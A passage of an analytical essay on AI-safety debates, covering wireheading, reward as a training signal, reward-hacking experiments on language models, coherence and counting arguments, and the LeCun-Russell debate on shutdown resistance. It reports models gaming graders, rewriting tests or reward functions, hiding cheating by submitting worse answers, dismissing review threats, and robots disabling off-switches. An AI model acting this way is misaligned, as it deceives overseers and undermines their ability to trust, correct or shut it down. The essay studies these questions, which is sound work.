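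In 2016 Tom Everitt and Hutter proposed keeping the reward signal but having the agent treat it as evidence about an unknown utility function, which the agent then tries to maximize. Without further restrictions, the agent might prefer actions that produce evidence of high utility. They therefore allowed only actions that met a condition on the agent's own beliefs, which removed the incentive to wirehead without requiring a list of forbidden actions.

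All these results concern idealised agents. No computer can run AIXI, which weighs every computable explanation of what it has seen. Dewey, Hibbard, and Everitt and Hutter stipulated what their agents would maximise. The proofs show that an agent that truly maximises its reward signal will wirehead if it can, and that other kinds of agent are possible, but they don't show which kind training will produce.

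### Reward as a chisel

Alex Turner took up that question in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He thought that many researchers had assumed that reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers, as if it followed from the definition. In his view reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", and what the agent ends up wanting depends on which grooves. The simplest training methods follow roughly this rule:

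change to the network = step size × (reward − average reward) × (direction that makes the last action more likely)

If a robot gets a reward of 1 for putting litter in a bin, and its average reward is 0.2, training strengthens whatever led to that action in proportion to the difference, 0.8. The training program uses the reward as a multiplier, so the robot's network need not observe the reward, predict it or have it as a goal.

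Turner strictly defined the "reward optimizer" he was arguing against. It reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward, like a person who prefers the pleasure of pizza to the pizza itself. Suppose the litter robot learns that its trainer gives rewards by pressing a button. Training has strengthened its thoughts about litter, not its thoughts about buttons, so Turner saw no reason for it to press the button itself. In his view it would even have a reason not to, because doing so would reinforce button-pressing and lead it to neglect litter.

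He also answered two arguments for the opposite view. The first was that mathematicians have proved that certain learning methods always arrive at the behaviour with the highest reward. But the proofs assume that the learner explores far more widely than any real agent would. If they applied to people, Turner wrote, your brain would eventually force you to cross the world to take cocaine. The second argument was that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replied that evolution selected for animals that leave many descendants, yet having descendants isn't what people care about most. And if the robot's goal is always the only red object in sight, training favours a robot that pursues red objects just as much as one that pursues reward.

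Turner agreed that AIXI would kill everyone and then wirehead, but he didn't think real systems resembled it. He expected some agents to care about reward a little, as people do. He said from the start that he hadn't analysed systems that begin as language models, and in a note added in September 2023 he restricted his argument to methods that adjust behaviour directly without using a model of the world.

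The pseudonymous writer Gwern thought these exceptions defeated Turner's claim. He argued that it covered only a narrow and largely obsolete class of learners that included neither people nor language models, and that models like Claude cheat on tests because they optimise reward. The last claim needs more evidence, since a model can learn a habit of cheating without having reward as its goal. In 2024 another user posted a question, *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, asking for proofs or experiments that would settle the dispute.

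Turner later complained that Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, had told a workshop that reinforcement learning trains reward maximisers, and had been incredulous when Turner disagreed. One commenter suggested that they might have been talking about different things, Bengio about the training process searching for high-reward behaviour and Turner about the trained system's goals. Turner was fairly sure that Bengio had meant the trained system.

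Olli Järviniemi praised the essay in a review, then withdrew the review and later reinstated it with a clarification. He still agreed that reward is not an AI's aim by definition. But he thought various forms of reward-seeking were very likely, and saw Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on software tests as an example.

By December 2025 Turner had moved somewhat towards his critics' position. He maintained that this kind of cheating is a different phenomenon, because the model finds an unintended way to pass a test without touching the reward itself. But he conceded he had overlooked that language models are trained on text about rewards, and about AIs that pursue them, before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning can therefore strengthen thoughts about reward from the start, which is not true for the litter robot.

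### Language models and their graders

The most direct test of wireheading so far used small models. Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to summarise news, do single-digit arithmetic and classify film reviews. In one version, the model graded its own answer, and that grade was its reward. In a second, the model still graded itself, but an outside measure set the reward. In a third, an outside measure set the reward and the model didn't grade itself. On summaries, Llama's reward in the first version rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. Its accuracy in the third version was about 0.20.

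They had also proved that this would earn the agent more reward. If an agent can always take an action that sets its reward to 1, and legitimate work never earns more than r, cheating is better by at least 1 − r. If r is 0.2, the advantage is at least 0.8, however heavily the agent weights later rewards.

Some of the grade inflation had nothing to do with reward. On summaries, the self-grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they counted toward reward and by about 0.55 when they did not. In arithmetic, Mistral inflated its grades but kept getting about three-quarters of the sums right, so it could cheat and still do the work. The experiment shows that training will lead a model to use an open route to the reward channel, but it doesn't show that either model wanted reward. Turner's rule predicts this result as well as Gwern's theory does, because high grades brought high rewards and training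 made high grades more likely.

Models also learn to disable other people's checks. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a coding exercise whose grader accepts a test function written by the model, as long as it runs without an error. After reinforcement learning, 49.8% of responses in one setting paired a wrong solution with a test it was bound to pass. *Countdown-Code* (2026) provides a similar testbed, in which a model can override the program that checks its answer or make the problem easier. Both setups depend on letting the model write to the code that judges it, but some companies hide their tests from the model.

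EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that a non-profit research group could not produce high rates of reward hacking in any training run it could afford. Many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts at the task, with errors that weak tests missed.

Language models gave mixed results in a game close to Ring and Orseau's delusion box. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted a set of older safety tests into text. In one, the agent waters tomatoes but can also go to a square from which every tomato looks watered. GPT-5-mini's visible reward averaged 13.26, against 3.41 for tomatoes it had really watered, whereas one of the Qwen models scored 5.01 on both. The prompts did not state the goal, so GPT-5-mini's result may not reflect intentional cheating. Its visible reward was also far below the maximum of about 55, which a dedicated wirehead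 would have approached.

Tampering with the reward itself, the main subject of Turner's essay, has been rarer. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes the best-known case. Researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that were progressively easier to game, then gave it a chance to rewrite its own reward function, something it had never practised doing. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of such studies, notes that the model did so in fewer than 1% of trials, after training that might never occur naturally. Turner cited the low rate as support for his view. The review adds that neither retraining the model to stop gaming nor training it to be harmless eliminated the behaviour.

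### Do models care about the reward?

A reward-seeking model can look identical to a cheating model, or to an honest one when the grader rewards honesty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy learned that OpenAI's automated grader rewards finishing a task no matter what, while the company's leaders want honesty. The other learned the reverse. Neither set of documents described how an AI behaves, so the models had no behaviour to imitate.

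The researchers tested two snapshots of OpenAI's o3, one from early in its reinforcement learning and one from late, before any safety training. Both snapshots had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that they needed to finish the job.

| Share of promises broken | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early snapshot | 40% | 24% |
| Late snapshot | 87% | 9% |

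The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. It also widened on a second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify reports.

The team had first tried the method on harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Over four snapshots, the model increasingly favored the grader over users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented European law. Its choices changed much less when the documents set two of the others against each other, so it hadn't simply become more obedient to everyone. In a separate comparison, training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised the grader's average influence on one style choice from 33 to 86 percentage points. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15.

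These results count against the strong version of Turner's claim. When the late snapshot believed that the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders wanted the task done, it usually gave up the task. That is close to Turner's own test for a reward optimiser, which is whether it would choose reward without the task over the task without reward. But an honest model would also keep a promise, so the match is imperfect. The documents contained a good deal about honesty, which may have made both snapshots more scrupulous. The rise also comes from a single training run, and the tests were mostly short programming tasks.

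Højmark and colleagues also define reward-seeking more broadly than Turner does, counting any model whose beliefs about the grader change its behaviour, whether it values reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. A forum post about the same o3 snapshots, *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, shows how hard it is to tell these two motives apart. The prompt asked for one kind of number, odd or even, and included a hint that the grader rewarded the other kind. The late snapshot often followed the hint, even when it was written in an obscure programming language. It sometimes did so after the prompt had said that this would be misaligned and that a human would review its reasoning. In some cases it concluded that the threat of review was a bluff.

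One commenter thought that only a model seeking reward in the task at hand would do something so blatant, since a model with secret long-term plans would avoid getting caught. The post's author disagreed, arguing that the model might expect nobody to retrain it over an odd number, and that its deliberations were so convoluted that they supported almost any interpretation. OpenAI's researchers had reported the same difficulty in March 2026, when they struggled to tell whether a model believed it was in training. After safety training, the released version of o3 followed the hint less often, but the two sides disagreed about how much of the drop came from removing the tendency and how much from teaching the model to recognise a trap.

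### Would it leave people alone?

This evidence gives Bach's theorem some support, because capable models do take shortcuts to a good score when training allows it. But none of them has stopped working altogether, as the Dude would. Models that cheat fake one task and move on to the next, which their training encourages by rewarding each task separately.

Models sometimes hide their cheating, too. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview in which a model obtained the correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This is a small-scale version of guarding the counter, because the model tried to keep people from interfering with a score it had not earned.

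Training a model to cheat in harmless ways may also lead it to cheat in harmful ones. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes models that learned from examples of minor cheating and then cheated in tests where doing so required causing serious harm and evading oversight. The tests were staged, and no experiment has yet given a model a realistic chance to secure its reward permanently. Even so, the people who check results could be an obstacle to a model that tends to fake them instead of doing the work.

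## Do real AI systems have utility functions at all?

Both sides of the wireheading dispute assumed that a powerful AI would maximise something, whether real paperclips or the number on a counter. Other critics thought this assumption was the original mistake. They said that ordinary software doesn't want anything, and that the people who worried about utility functions had never shown that an AI would have one.

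### The Google Maps objection

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known version of this case in May 2012. Donors had been asking him about the Singularity Institute, and he posted a long critique of it on LessWrong, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Another user copied his second objection into a separate thread, *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*.

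Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores many possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one. If the user dislikes the route, nothing in the program would make it trick them into taking it. Tools and agents both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. An agent then carries out the action, whereas a tool explains the calculation to a person. Nothing instructs the tool to maximise anything, so Karnofsky called it a category error to say that it "wants" something.

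He thought programmers could keep calculating and acting separate in nearly all software, including software far cleverer than people. He also thought a tool could help them test a utility function before they gave it to an agent. He complained that the institute's literature assumed AIs would be agents, and that Omohundro's paper on AI drives included goals in its definition of AI. The complaint was fair, because an argument that assumes an AI has goals can't show that it will have them.

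Yudkowsky answered for the institute in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He said that a superintelligent Google Maps would need four parts that nobody knew how to build. It would have to understand what the user wants, predict the consequences of actions, find good plans without checking every possible one, and explain its choice. Explaining the choice is harder than it sounds. The full explanation for a chess computer's advice to move a pawn is a tree of billions of possible moves. If an AI recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to check that the protein will fold as predicted, and would have to take the advice on faith.

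Asking for plans that people can understand would bring other problems. Yudkowsky borrowed a commenter's example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI tells him he will certainly die of it soon, and he kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. The example works only if the AI chooses its report for the effect it will have, which Karnofsky's tool was not supposed to do. But nobody can read a tree of billions of moves, so the program must choose what to leave out, and Karnofsky hadn't said how.

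Yudkowsky also disputed that most software gives advice, pointing out that computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without human approval. A system administrator commenting on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* said that at his job, once one of his programs answered a question reliably, he let it act with as little human input as possible. A commenter in the other thread imagined a tool that reports its plan for "peace on earth" and prompts the user to press Enter, with only crickets left two years later.

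One reader summed up the institute's position as "Any sufficiently advanced tool is indistinguishable from an agent" and asked for a proof. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't believe this. He claimed that faulty mathematics would be about as deadly whether the system was called a tool or an agent, but he did not completely deny that a tool might be safer, so the two men were closer than their posts suggested.

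In September 2016 Karnofsky, who was by then helping to run a grant-making organisation, announced in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he had become an advocate of work on AI risk. In a longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he explains that the tool argument had mattered to him partly because he thought it explained why AI experts ignored the institute. He had assumed they had good reasons, and this seemed the most likely one. Then he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met people in the field who had no particular reason for ignoring it. When Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out the next year, he saw no AI researcher use the tool argument against it.

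He also argued on technical grounds that reinforcement learning might make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool, and that deep learning produces programs that are hard to inspect. He still thought tools had some potential.

A later commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, wrote that both sides had been "fairly wrong". In the commenter's view, AI systems had become far more general than the tool camp expected, yet remained "extremely non-agentic". The second claim no longer holds, since companies have turned the same kind of model into agents that write and run code and use websites for hours. The system administrator's forecast has proved more accurate than either side's.

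### Economists' utility and programmers' utility

Karnofsky had conceded that one could fit a utility function to Google Maps, "as to any set of actions". Another commenter in the 2012 discussion thought people were confusing two kinds of utility function. Economists use the first kind to predict, inaccurately, what humans will choose. The second is a mathematical function that a program uses to turn a description of the world into a number. The commenter argued that this second kind concerns the real world only if a reader imagines that it does, and that a capable program would maximise it by tampering with the inputs. Nobody knew how to build a maximiser of the first kind, the commenter said, and it might be impossible.

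The distinction is sound and resembles Armstrong's distinction between prescriptive and descriptive utility functions. The prediction about tampering is too sweeping, for the reasons Dewey and Hibbard gave in the wireheading dispute.

Loosemore made a related complaint in 2015, while defending his paper on the dopamine nanny. He said his critics on LessWrong couldn't imagine any way to control an AI except a utility function attached to a stack of goals. He said he had rejected that design in the mid-1980s, and that every AI builder he had met at the symposium where he gave the paper considered it unworkable. One critic answered that reinforcement learners have the same problems without such a design.

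A few like-minded colleagues are weak evidence about what AI will look like, but Loosemore was right about the engineering. Today's language models contain no line of code that scores states of the world. Developers do use scores to train them, but, as Turner argued, those scores need not become the models' goals. The descriptive sense of utility is harder to dismiss.

### The money pump

Suppose an AI prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples. It will pay a penny to swap any fruit for one it prefers, and it starts with an apple.

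| Trade | The AI gives | The AI gets | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apple and 1 cent | Cherry | 1 cent |
| 2 | Cherry and 1 cent | Banana | 2 cents |
| 3 | Banana and 1 cent | Apple | 3 cents |

The AI has its apple back and is three cents poorer. A trader who repeated this 1,000 times would make $30. No utility function can describe these preferences, because the apple would need a higher number than the banana, the banana a higher number than the cherry, and the cherry a higher number than the apple.

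These are called coherence arguments, and they apply to gambles as well as fruit. They try to show that if an agent breaks the rules of expected utility, some other strategy would sometimes do better and never do worse. Yudkowsky argued that a highly capable AI would not miss such gains, so it would look to us like a maximiser of expected utility. Many readers further reasoned that maximisers seek resources and resist interference, so the mathematics itself shows that advanced AI is dangerous.

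Rohin Shah, then an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, disputed this further step in 2018. His *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* accepts the theorems but points out that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches threatens nobody, but it maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to every complete history of the world in which the robot makes exactly the twitches it does make, and 0 to every other history.

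The trick also works for the AI with the fruit, which may enjoy trading. The money pump works only if we assume that an apple is worth the same to the AI however the AI got it, and the theorems don't restrict what an agent can care about. In the comments under his post, Shah asked readers to imagine a universe without chance, where the AI predicts everything perfectly. The theorem then implies only that an AI that chooses A over B and B over C also chooses A over C. He thought it should seem strange that anyone could infer human extinction from that.

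### What has to be added

Several people answered Shah. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* called his argument technically sound but said it missed an important connection between coherence and goals. A defender of the original argument, who said the dispute had resurfaced on Twitter, explained the connection through training. Reinforcement learning usually grades an AI on results, so it would eliminate a preference for going in circles as quickly as it would eliminate a tendency to spend resources going in circles.

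Another commenter replied that this fills a gap Shah had correctly identified. The argument for danger needs one premise that the AI cares about outcomes and another about what a capable agent that cares about outcomes will do. Coherence is relevant to the second. Training on results is a fairly good reason to believe the first, but it is a fact about how companies build AI and is not part of any theorem.

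Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, gave the most developed answer in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). She objected that Shah had asked what coherence logically rules out, when the useful question is what it makes more likely. She also thought he had looked only at behaviour. In one of her examples, two couples sit in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the rest, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second will probably drive off once the couple agrees.

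Her more realistic case is an assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It accepts an upgrade to $7 that adds morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for a worse membership than the original $5 one. One could invent a utility function that makes this sequence ideal. But if the assistant really wants its owner to have a good membership and more money, both it and its makers have a reason to change how it makes choices. After the change, it would probably pursue ordinary things like money more efficiently, and would be very unlikely to start valuing one exact sequence of purchases.

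Grace admitted that nobody knows how strong this pressure is, and it has not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. Richard Ngo, who wrote the top-voted reply on Grace's LessWrong post, thought the missing piece was an account of what it would mean for a real agent to be a coherent maximiser. Grace stipulated her assistant's preferences, whereas somebody studying an actual AI would have to find them first.

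In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley rejected an earlier step in the argument. In his view, the theorems people cite do not imply that agents must maximise expected utility or else follow a strategy that is plainly worse than another. The main problem is completeness, the assumption that an agent can compare any two options. Suppose an AI can't rank a job in Paris against a job in Rome, even if the Paris job pays slightly more. It could swap the better-paid Paris job for the Rome job, then swap the Rome job for the worse-paid Paris job, and end up with something it likes less than what it had. But it could avoid this loss by remembering what it gave up and refusing anything worse. It would then be safe from the money pump without having a single utility function.

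A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* called the title "just straightforwardly wrong" because the theorems exist, and considered completeness a reasonable assumption. The complaint about the title is fair, but it doesn't address the example.

### Counting possible goals

Pessimists have often argued that if training does produce an AI that cares about outcomes, it will probably care about the wrong ones, because there are so many more of them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined a version of this argument in a 2023 report on scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its makers' aims during training to gain power later. In this version, an honest AI needs fairly specific goals to do well in training, while a schemer can do well with almost any long-term goal, since behaving well for now serves all of them. There seem to be more possible schemers, so training seems more likely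 to produce one.

Two machine-learning researchers, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, attacked this reasoning in a February 2024 post, "Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom". They noted that the same reasoning predicts that neural networks never learn anything general. A standard test of handwritten digit recognition has 10,000 pictures that the network has not seen in training. There are 10^10,000 ways to label them, and nearly all get about one picture in ten right. Yet even simple networks get more than 95% right. Counting the possible solutions therefore does little to predict which one training will find.

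They also objected to picturing a goal as a slot in the network that training could fill with honesty or paperclips. They thought a network learns many habits suited to different situations, and that "goal" is a word people use to summarise those habits. This is close to Loosemore's view of the mind, though the two views came from experience with different technologies.

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted the programs that produce behaviours, not the behaviours themselves. Among programs 30 bits long, a rule that takes 10 bits to write leaves 20 bits free, so 2^20, or about a million, programs follow it, while only one program follows a rule that needs all 30 bits. Simple rules are therefore more common among programs, and networks should generalise, as they do. Carlsmith himself had put more weight on a looser version of the argument,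 in which he claimed only that scheming is compatible with so many goals that nobody should dismiss it without a positive reason.

Hubinger's reply preserves counting as a method but makes it much less useful to pessimists. They would have to show that schemers are simple to write, and nobody knows how to measure that in a real network. The digit example is also limited because the test pictures closely resemble the training pictures, whereas a powerful AI might face choices unlike anything in its training.

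### Five hundred outcomes

Since 2025, researchers have tried to measure the AI preferences that people in these debates could only make assumptions about. For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote short descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked which they would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They usually asked each question ten times and presented the outcomes in both orders.

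They then looked for numbers that would explain the answers. Each outcome x got an average utility μ and an amount of noise σ², and the predicted chance of choosing x over y was

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ converts a distance into a probability. If x is one point better than y and each has a noise of 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

The fit improved as models got larger. The researchers also checked random triples of outcomes for cycles like the one with the fruit. A model that answered by tossing a coin would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, and the largest models did so in fewer than 1%. That is impressive, but a single cycle is enough for a money pump. The 500 outcomes make up 20.7 million triples, so a rate just under 1% would still leave about 200,000 cycles.

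Shah's objection has less force here than against the theorems. The researchers fixed the list of outcomes beforehand, so a model's cyclic preferences could not be explained away as an unusual preference for certain histories. The utility function is also informative, because it covers 124,750 pairs of outcomes with 1,000 fitted numbers and correctly predicted most answers to questions the researchers had held back.

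The result that spread furthest was about "exchange rates". The researchers asked about different numbers of lives in different countries and fitted the curve U = a ln(N) + b for each country, where N is the number of lives. They concluded that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's.

The formula makes such ratios sensitive to a. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate is e raised to the power of the difference in b divided by a. With a difference of 0.23, the rate is 1.26 when a is 1, and 10 when a is 0.1. A large exchange rate can therefore mean that nationality strongly affects a model's preferences, or that the number of people hardly affects them.

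Critics have also questioned the forced choice, which has no option for rating two outcomes as equal. Mazeika and colleagues anticipated this and found that models tend to express indifference by picking the same letter whichever order the options appear in. GPT-4o answered "A" in either order when offered $3,000 or a car, but it consistently chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Averaging over both orders turns the repeated "A" into an even split. The rankings also held up in GPT-4o and its smaller version when the researchers changed the language, added typos or put the question inside a programming task.

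Other measurements have been less stable. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models' taste in films, cites work by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell in which scores for a model's cultural values varied widely with the format and phrasing of the questions. A model's apparent consistency may depend on how much the questioner averages its answers across formats and phrasings.

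Another doubt is that the utilities Mazeika and colleagues measured without assigning the model a character may belong to the assistant character that companies train their models to play, and might change if the model played a different one. In an experiment reported in their appendix, they had a language model answer as various American politicians. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while its utilities as Sanders and as Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. The same model can thus produce very different utility functions depending on a sentence at the top of the prompt.

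### One ranking or several?

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applied a stricter test than counting cycles. Suppose a model chooses A over B 80% of the time and B over C 70% of the time. If it has one ranking and makes random errors, it should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. A rate of 75% would break this rule without creating a cycle. Every model broke the rule significantly often on every dataset, even when the wording and the order of the options stayed the same. Several rankings predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking did.

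This counts against a single utility function, but not decisively. The rule holds only if the model's judgments are equally noisy for every outcome, and Mazeika and colleagues let the noise differ between outcomes. If C is vague and the model's judgments of it are erratic, choices between A and C will move towards 50%, so 75% is quite possible with one underlying ranking.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (June 2026) found the opposite pattern, with consistent answers but doubtful effects on behaviour. The researchers asked seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, to choose between religions, animals, countries and policies. For each model and subject, they fitted one ranking and used it to predict answers they had held back. Its predictions were right 94.4% of the time on average and never less than 88.9%. When the researchers tested whether these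 preferences worked as incentives, they reported a gap between the models' utilities and their behaviour.

Mazeika and colleagues found some connection between the preferences they measured in models and the models' answers to open questions. When asked which painting to save from a burning museum, for example, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time. But these tests covered only what models say, while the maximisers that people argued about on SL4 would act on their preferences.

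## Does any goal give a machine reason to resist being switched off?

A machine can act on its preferences only while it is running, so Omohundro's chess robot resists anyone who tries to unplug it. If he was right, almost any goal will give a machine a reason to stay on, even if nobody builds a fear of death into it. In September 2019, several of the best-known AI researchers argued about this claim on Facebook.

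### Horns and coffee

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, started the thread by sharing "Don't Fear the Terminator", his *Scientific American* article with the neuroscientist Tony Zador. LeCun and Zador argued that people overestimate the danger of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. Intelligence doesn't produce that drive "any more than horns do", they wrote, and AI never had to evolve a survival instinct as animals did. Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, copied the exchange there as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019), and without his copy few people could find it today.

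A commenter named Elliot Olds objected that people who worry about AI don't assume any such drive. He argued that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist a shutdown because being switched off would interfere with making money, and would seek power because power would help it make more. Olds said he had never seen LeCun address this point.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, then gave the example that most people remember. A robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. However small the risk, the robot's best plan includes pressing the button, even if it has no hatred, love of power or survival instinct. Russell described the example as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent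 collects rewards as it moves between states with known probabilities. He said nobody could answer the point because it was "a simple mathematical observation".

### The sums behind the example

Russell gave no numbers, but a few invented ones help show what his example proves. In a milder version, the robot can only disable its own switch. Coffee is worth 1, the chance that someone switches the robot off first is 5%, and the time and effort of disabling the switch subtract 0.01.

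- Leave the switch alone: 0.95 × 1 = 0.95
- Disable the switch: 1 − 0.01 = 0.99

The robot disables the switch, as Russell said it would. But his claim that it would do so "however small" the risk of being switched off holds only if disabling the switch doesn't reduce the robot's utility. If reaching the goal is worth 1 and disabling the switch subtracts 0.01, a robot that faced less than a 1% risk would leave the switch alone.

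LeCun replied that designers would add a safeguard to the objective. If they subtract 0.1 for touching the switch, disabling it is worth 0.89. Leaving it working is worth 0.95, even with the risk of being switched off, so the robot leaves it alone. Both LeCun's and Russell's calculations are correct.

Suppose the robot can also lock the kitchen door so that nobody can reach the switch. Locking it lowers the robot's utility by 0.02. The designers never thought of the door, so they set no separate penalty for locking it.

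| Plan | Score without the penalty | Score with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Disable the switch | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Lock the kitchen door | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Because of the penalty, the robot has learned to lock the door. The designers could penalise locking doors too, but then they would have to anticipate tactics involving windows, decoys and spare robots. They could instead penalise anything that makes a shutdown less likely. But fetching the coffee quickly gives people less time to reach the switch, so the robot would have a reason to fetch it slowly.

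The size of the penalty also matters. LeCun pointed out that the robot has no reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee, which is true if its job is to deliver one cup. But suppose the job lasts 100 mornings, and each morning there is a 5% chance that someone switches the robot off for good before it delivers. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect to deliver about 19 cups. If it disables the switch on the first day, it delivers all 100, so the designers would need a penalty for disabling the switch worth more than 81 cups to stop it.

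Russell's mathematics shows that a machine with a fixed goal can have a reason to resist shutdown even without a survival instinct, but not that sensible designers would build such a machine. The dispute is about whether designers can foresee every such loophole, or at least close each one before it does serious harm.

### Brakes, clicks and police

LeCun said he understood the argument perfectly well. Russell had told *Vanity Fair* that people had explained it to LeCun "in very simple terms", and LeCun took this as calling him stupid. He thought the argument mattered only in a fantasy world where people could design superintelligent machines but would give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He compared such machines to cars without brakes, which would kill people but which nobody builds.

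Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, also asked why anyone would build machines that didn't share our values, although she accepted that giving them those values was still a research problem. Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, answered that there are too many caveats to write into an objective one by one, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before it is safe. Russell said people build such machines all the time, citing social media software that maximises clicks.

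LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and time spent in the app about two years earlier. Russell said this made his point, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun found the story unremarkable, because the company had noticed the bad effects and corrected them.

Both men could fairly use the example, because capable engineers had chosen a bad objective and then replaced it. But Facebook's software could not oppose the change, and Russell was worried about machines that would resist such changes.

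LeCun later listed points he hoped everyone could accept. Nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objective and must do so whenever bad effects appear. Teaching a machine small corrections should also be easy, like educating a child. He thought they disagreed only about the risk of accidentally building a powerful system whose objective was both bad and "(somehow) un-modifiable". By writing "somehow", he skipped part of the argument he was answering. A robot whose goal is to fetch coffee will fetch less of it if someone changes its goal to fetching tea, so it has a reason to resist the update as well as being switched off.

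LeCun also claimed that existential threats to humanity "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell answered with climate change, which many people consider close to an existential threat, though no oil company set out to cause it. This is a good counterexample to LeCun's claim as he worded it, but it is weak evidence about software, because a company consists of people who could have known better.

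Zador objected to the word "optimal", arguing that killing people is risky for a robot that isn't all-powerful because others may retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. In the one-cup example, disabling the switch isn't worthwhile if there is more than a 4% chance that people will destroy the robot for doing so. An all-powerful robot could protect its switch in many other ways, such as putting a force field around it.

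Russell responded sarcastically to this objection, asking whether 2 + 2 was no longer 4 because one of the 2s might have been a 3. His better reply was that designers also want to avoid a robot that puts a force field around its switch. Zador answered by comparing the killer robot to someone who has to find two numbers that add up to 4 and picks 642 and −638, a correct answer that few people would think of. This was a good reason to doubt that the robot would kill anyone, but people still couldn't turn it off if it used a force field instead.

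As a last safeguard, LeCun proposed a second AI built only to stop the first. He compared it to a police force with authority over machines but not people. If an AI became too clever for humans to set its objectives, an equally powerful AI could set them. He likened this to a common method of training image generators, in which one network makes pictures and another, the discriminator, judges whether they are real. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and knew the method well, replied that learned judges tend to be biased, and that a generator trained against a fixed one ends up making the same kind of picture repeatedly. Hibbard's happiness classifier had raised the same worry, that a powerful AI would look for whatever its judge overrates.

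LeCun remarked that until somebody had the beginnings of a design for an intelligent, autonomous machine, the participants were "arguing about the sex of angels". Russell called this a very weak argument and wrote that the worry applies to any system that optimises a fixed objective, which covers nearly all existing AI. LeCun's reply, late in the thread, was his most interesting point, and Russell did not answer it. LeCun wrote that engineers train AI systems in advance to do well on an objective, and that the finished systems then carry out their task "with no regards to the objective", so they have no way to depart from their training in pursuit of it. This anticipates Turner's argument that a reward need not become a machine's goal.

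### A robot that isn't sure

Russell wanted to stop giving machines fixed objectives. He thought a machine should be uncertain about what people want, and should leave alone anything whose value to them is unclear.

The coffee example shows how this could help. Suppose the robot believes people reach for the switch only when fetching the coffee would do harm, which it scores at −10. Disabling the switch is now worth 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−10) − 0.01 = 0.44, while leaving it alone is still worth 0.95. Unlike LeCun's penalty, this belief also keeps the robot from locking the door, which is worth 0.43, without a specific rule about doors.

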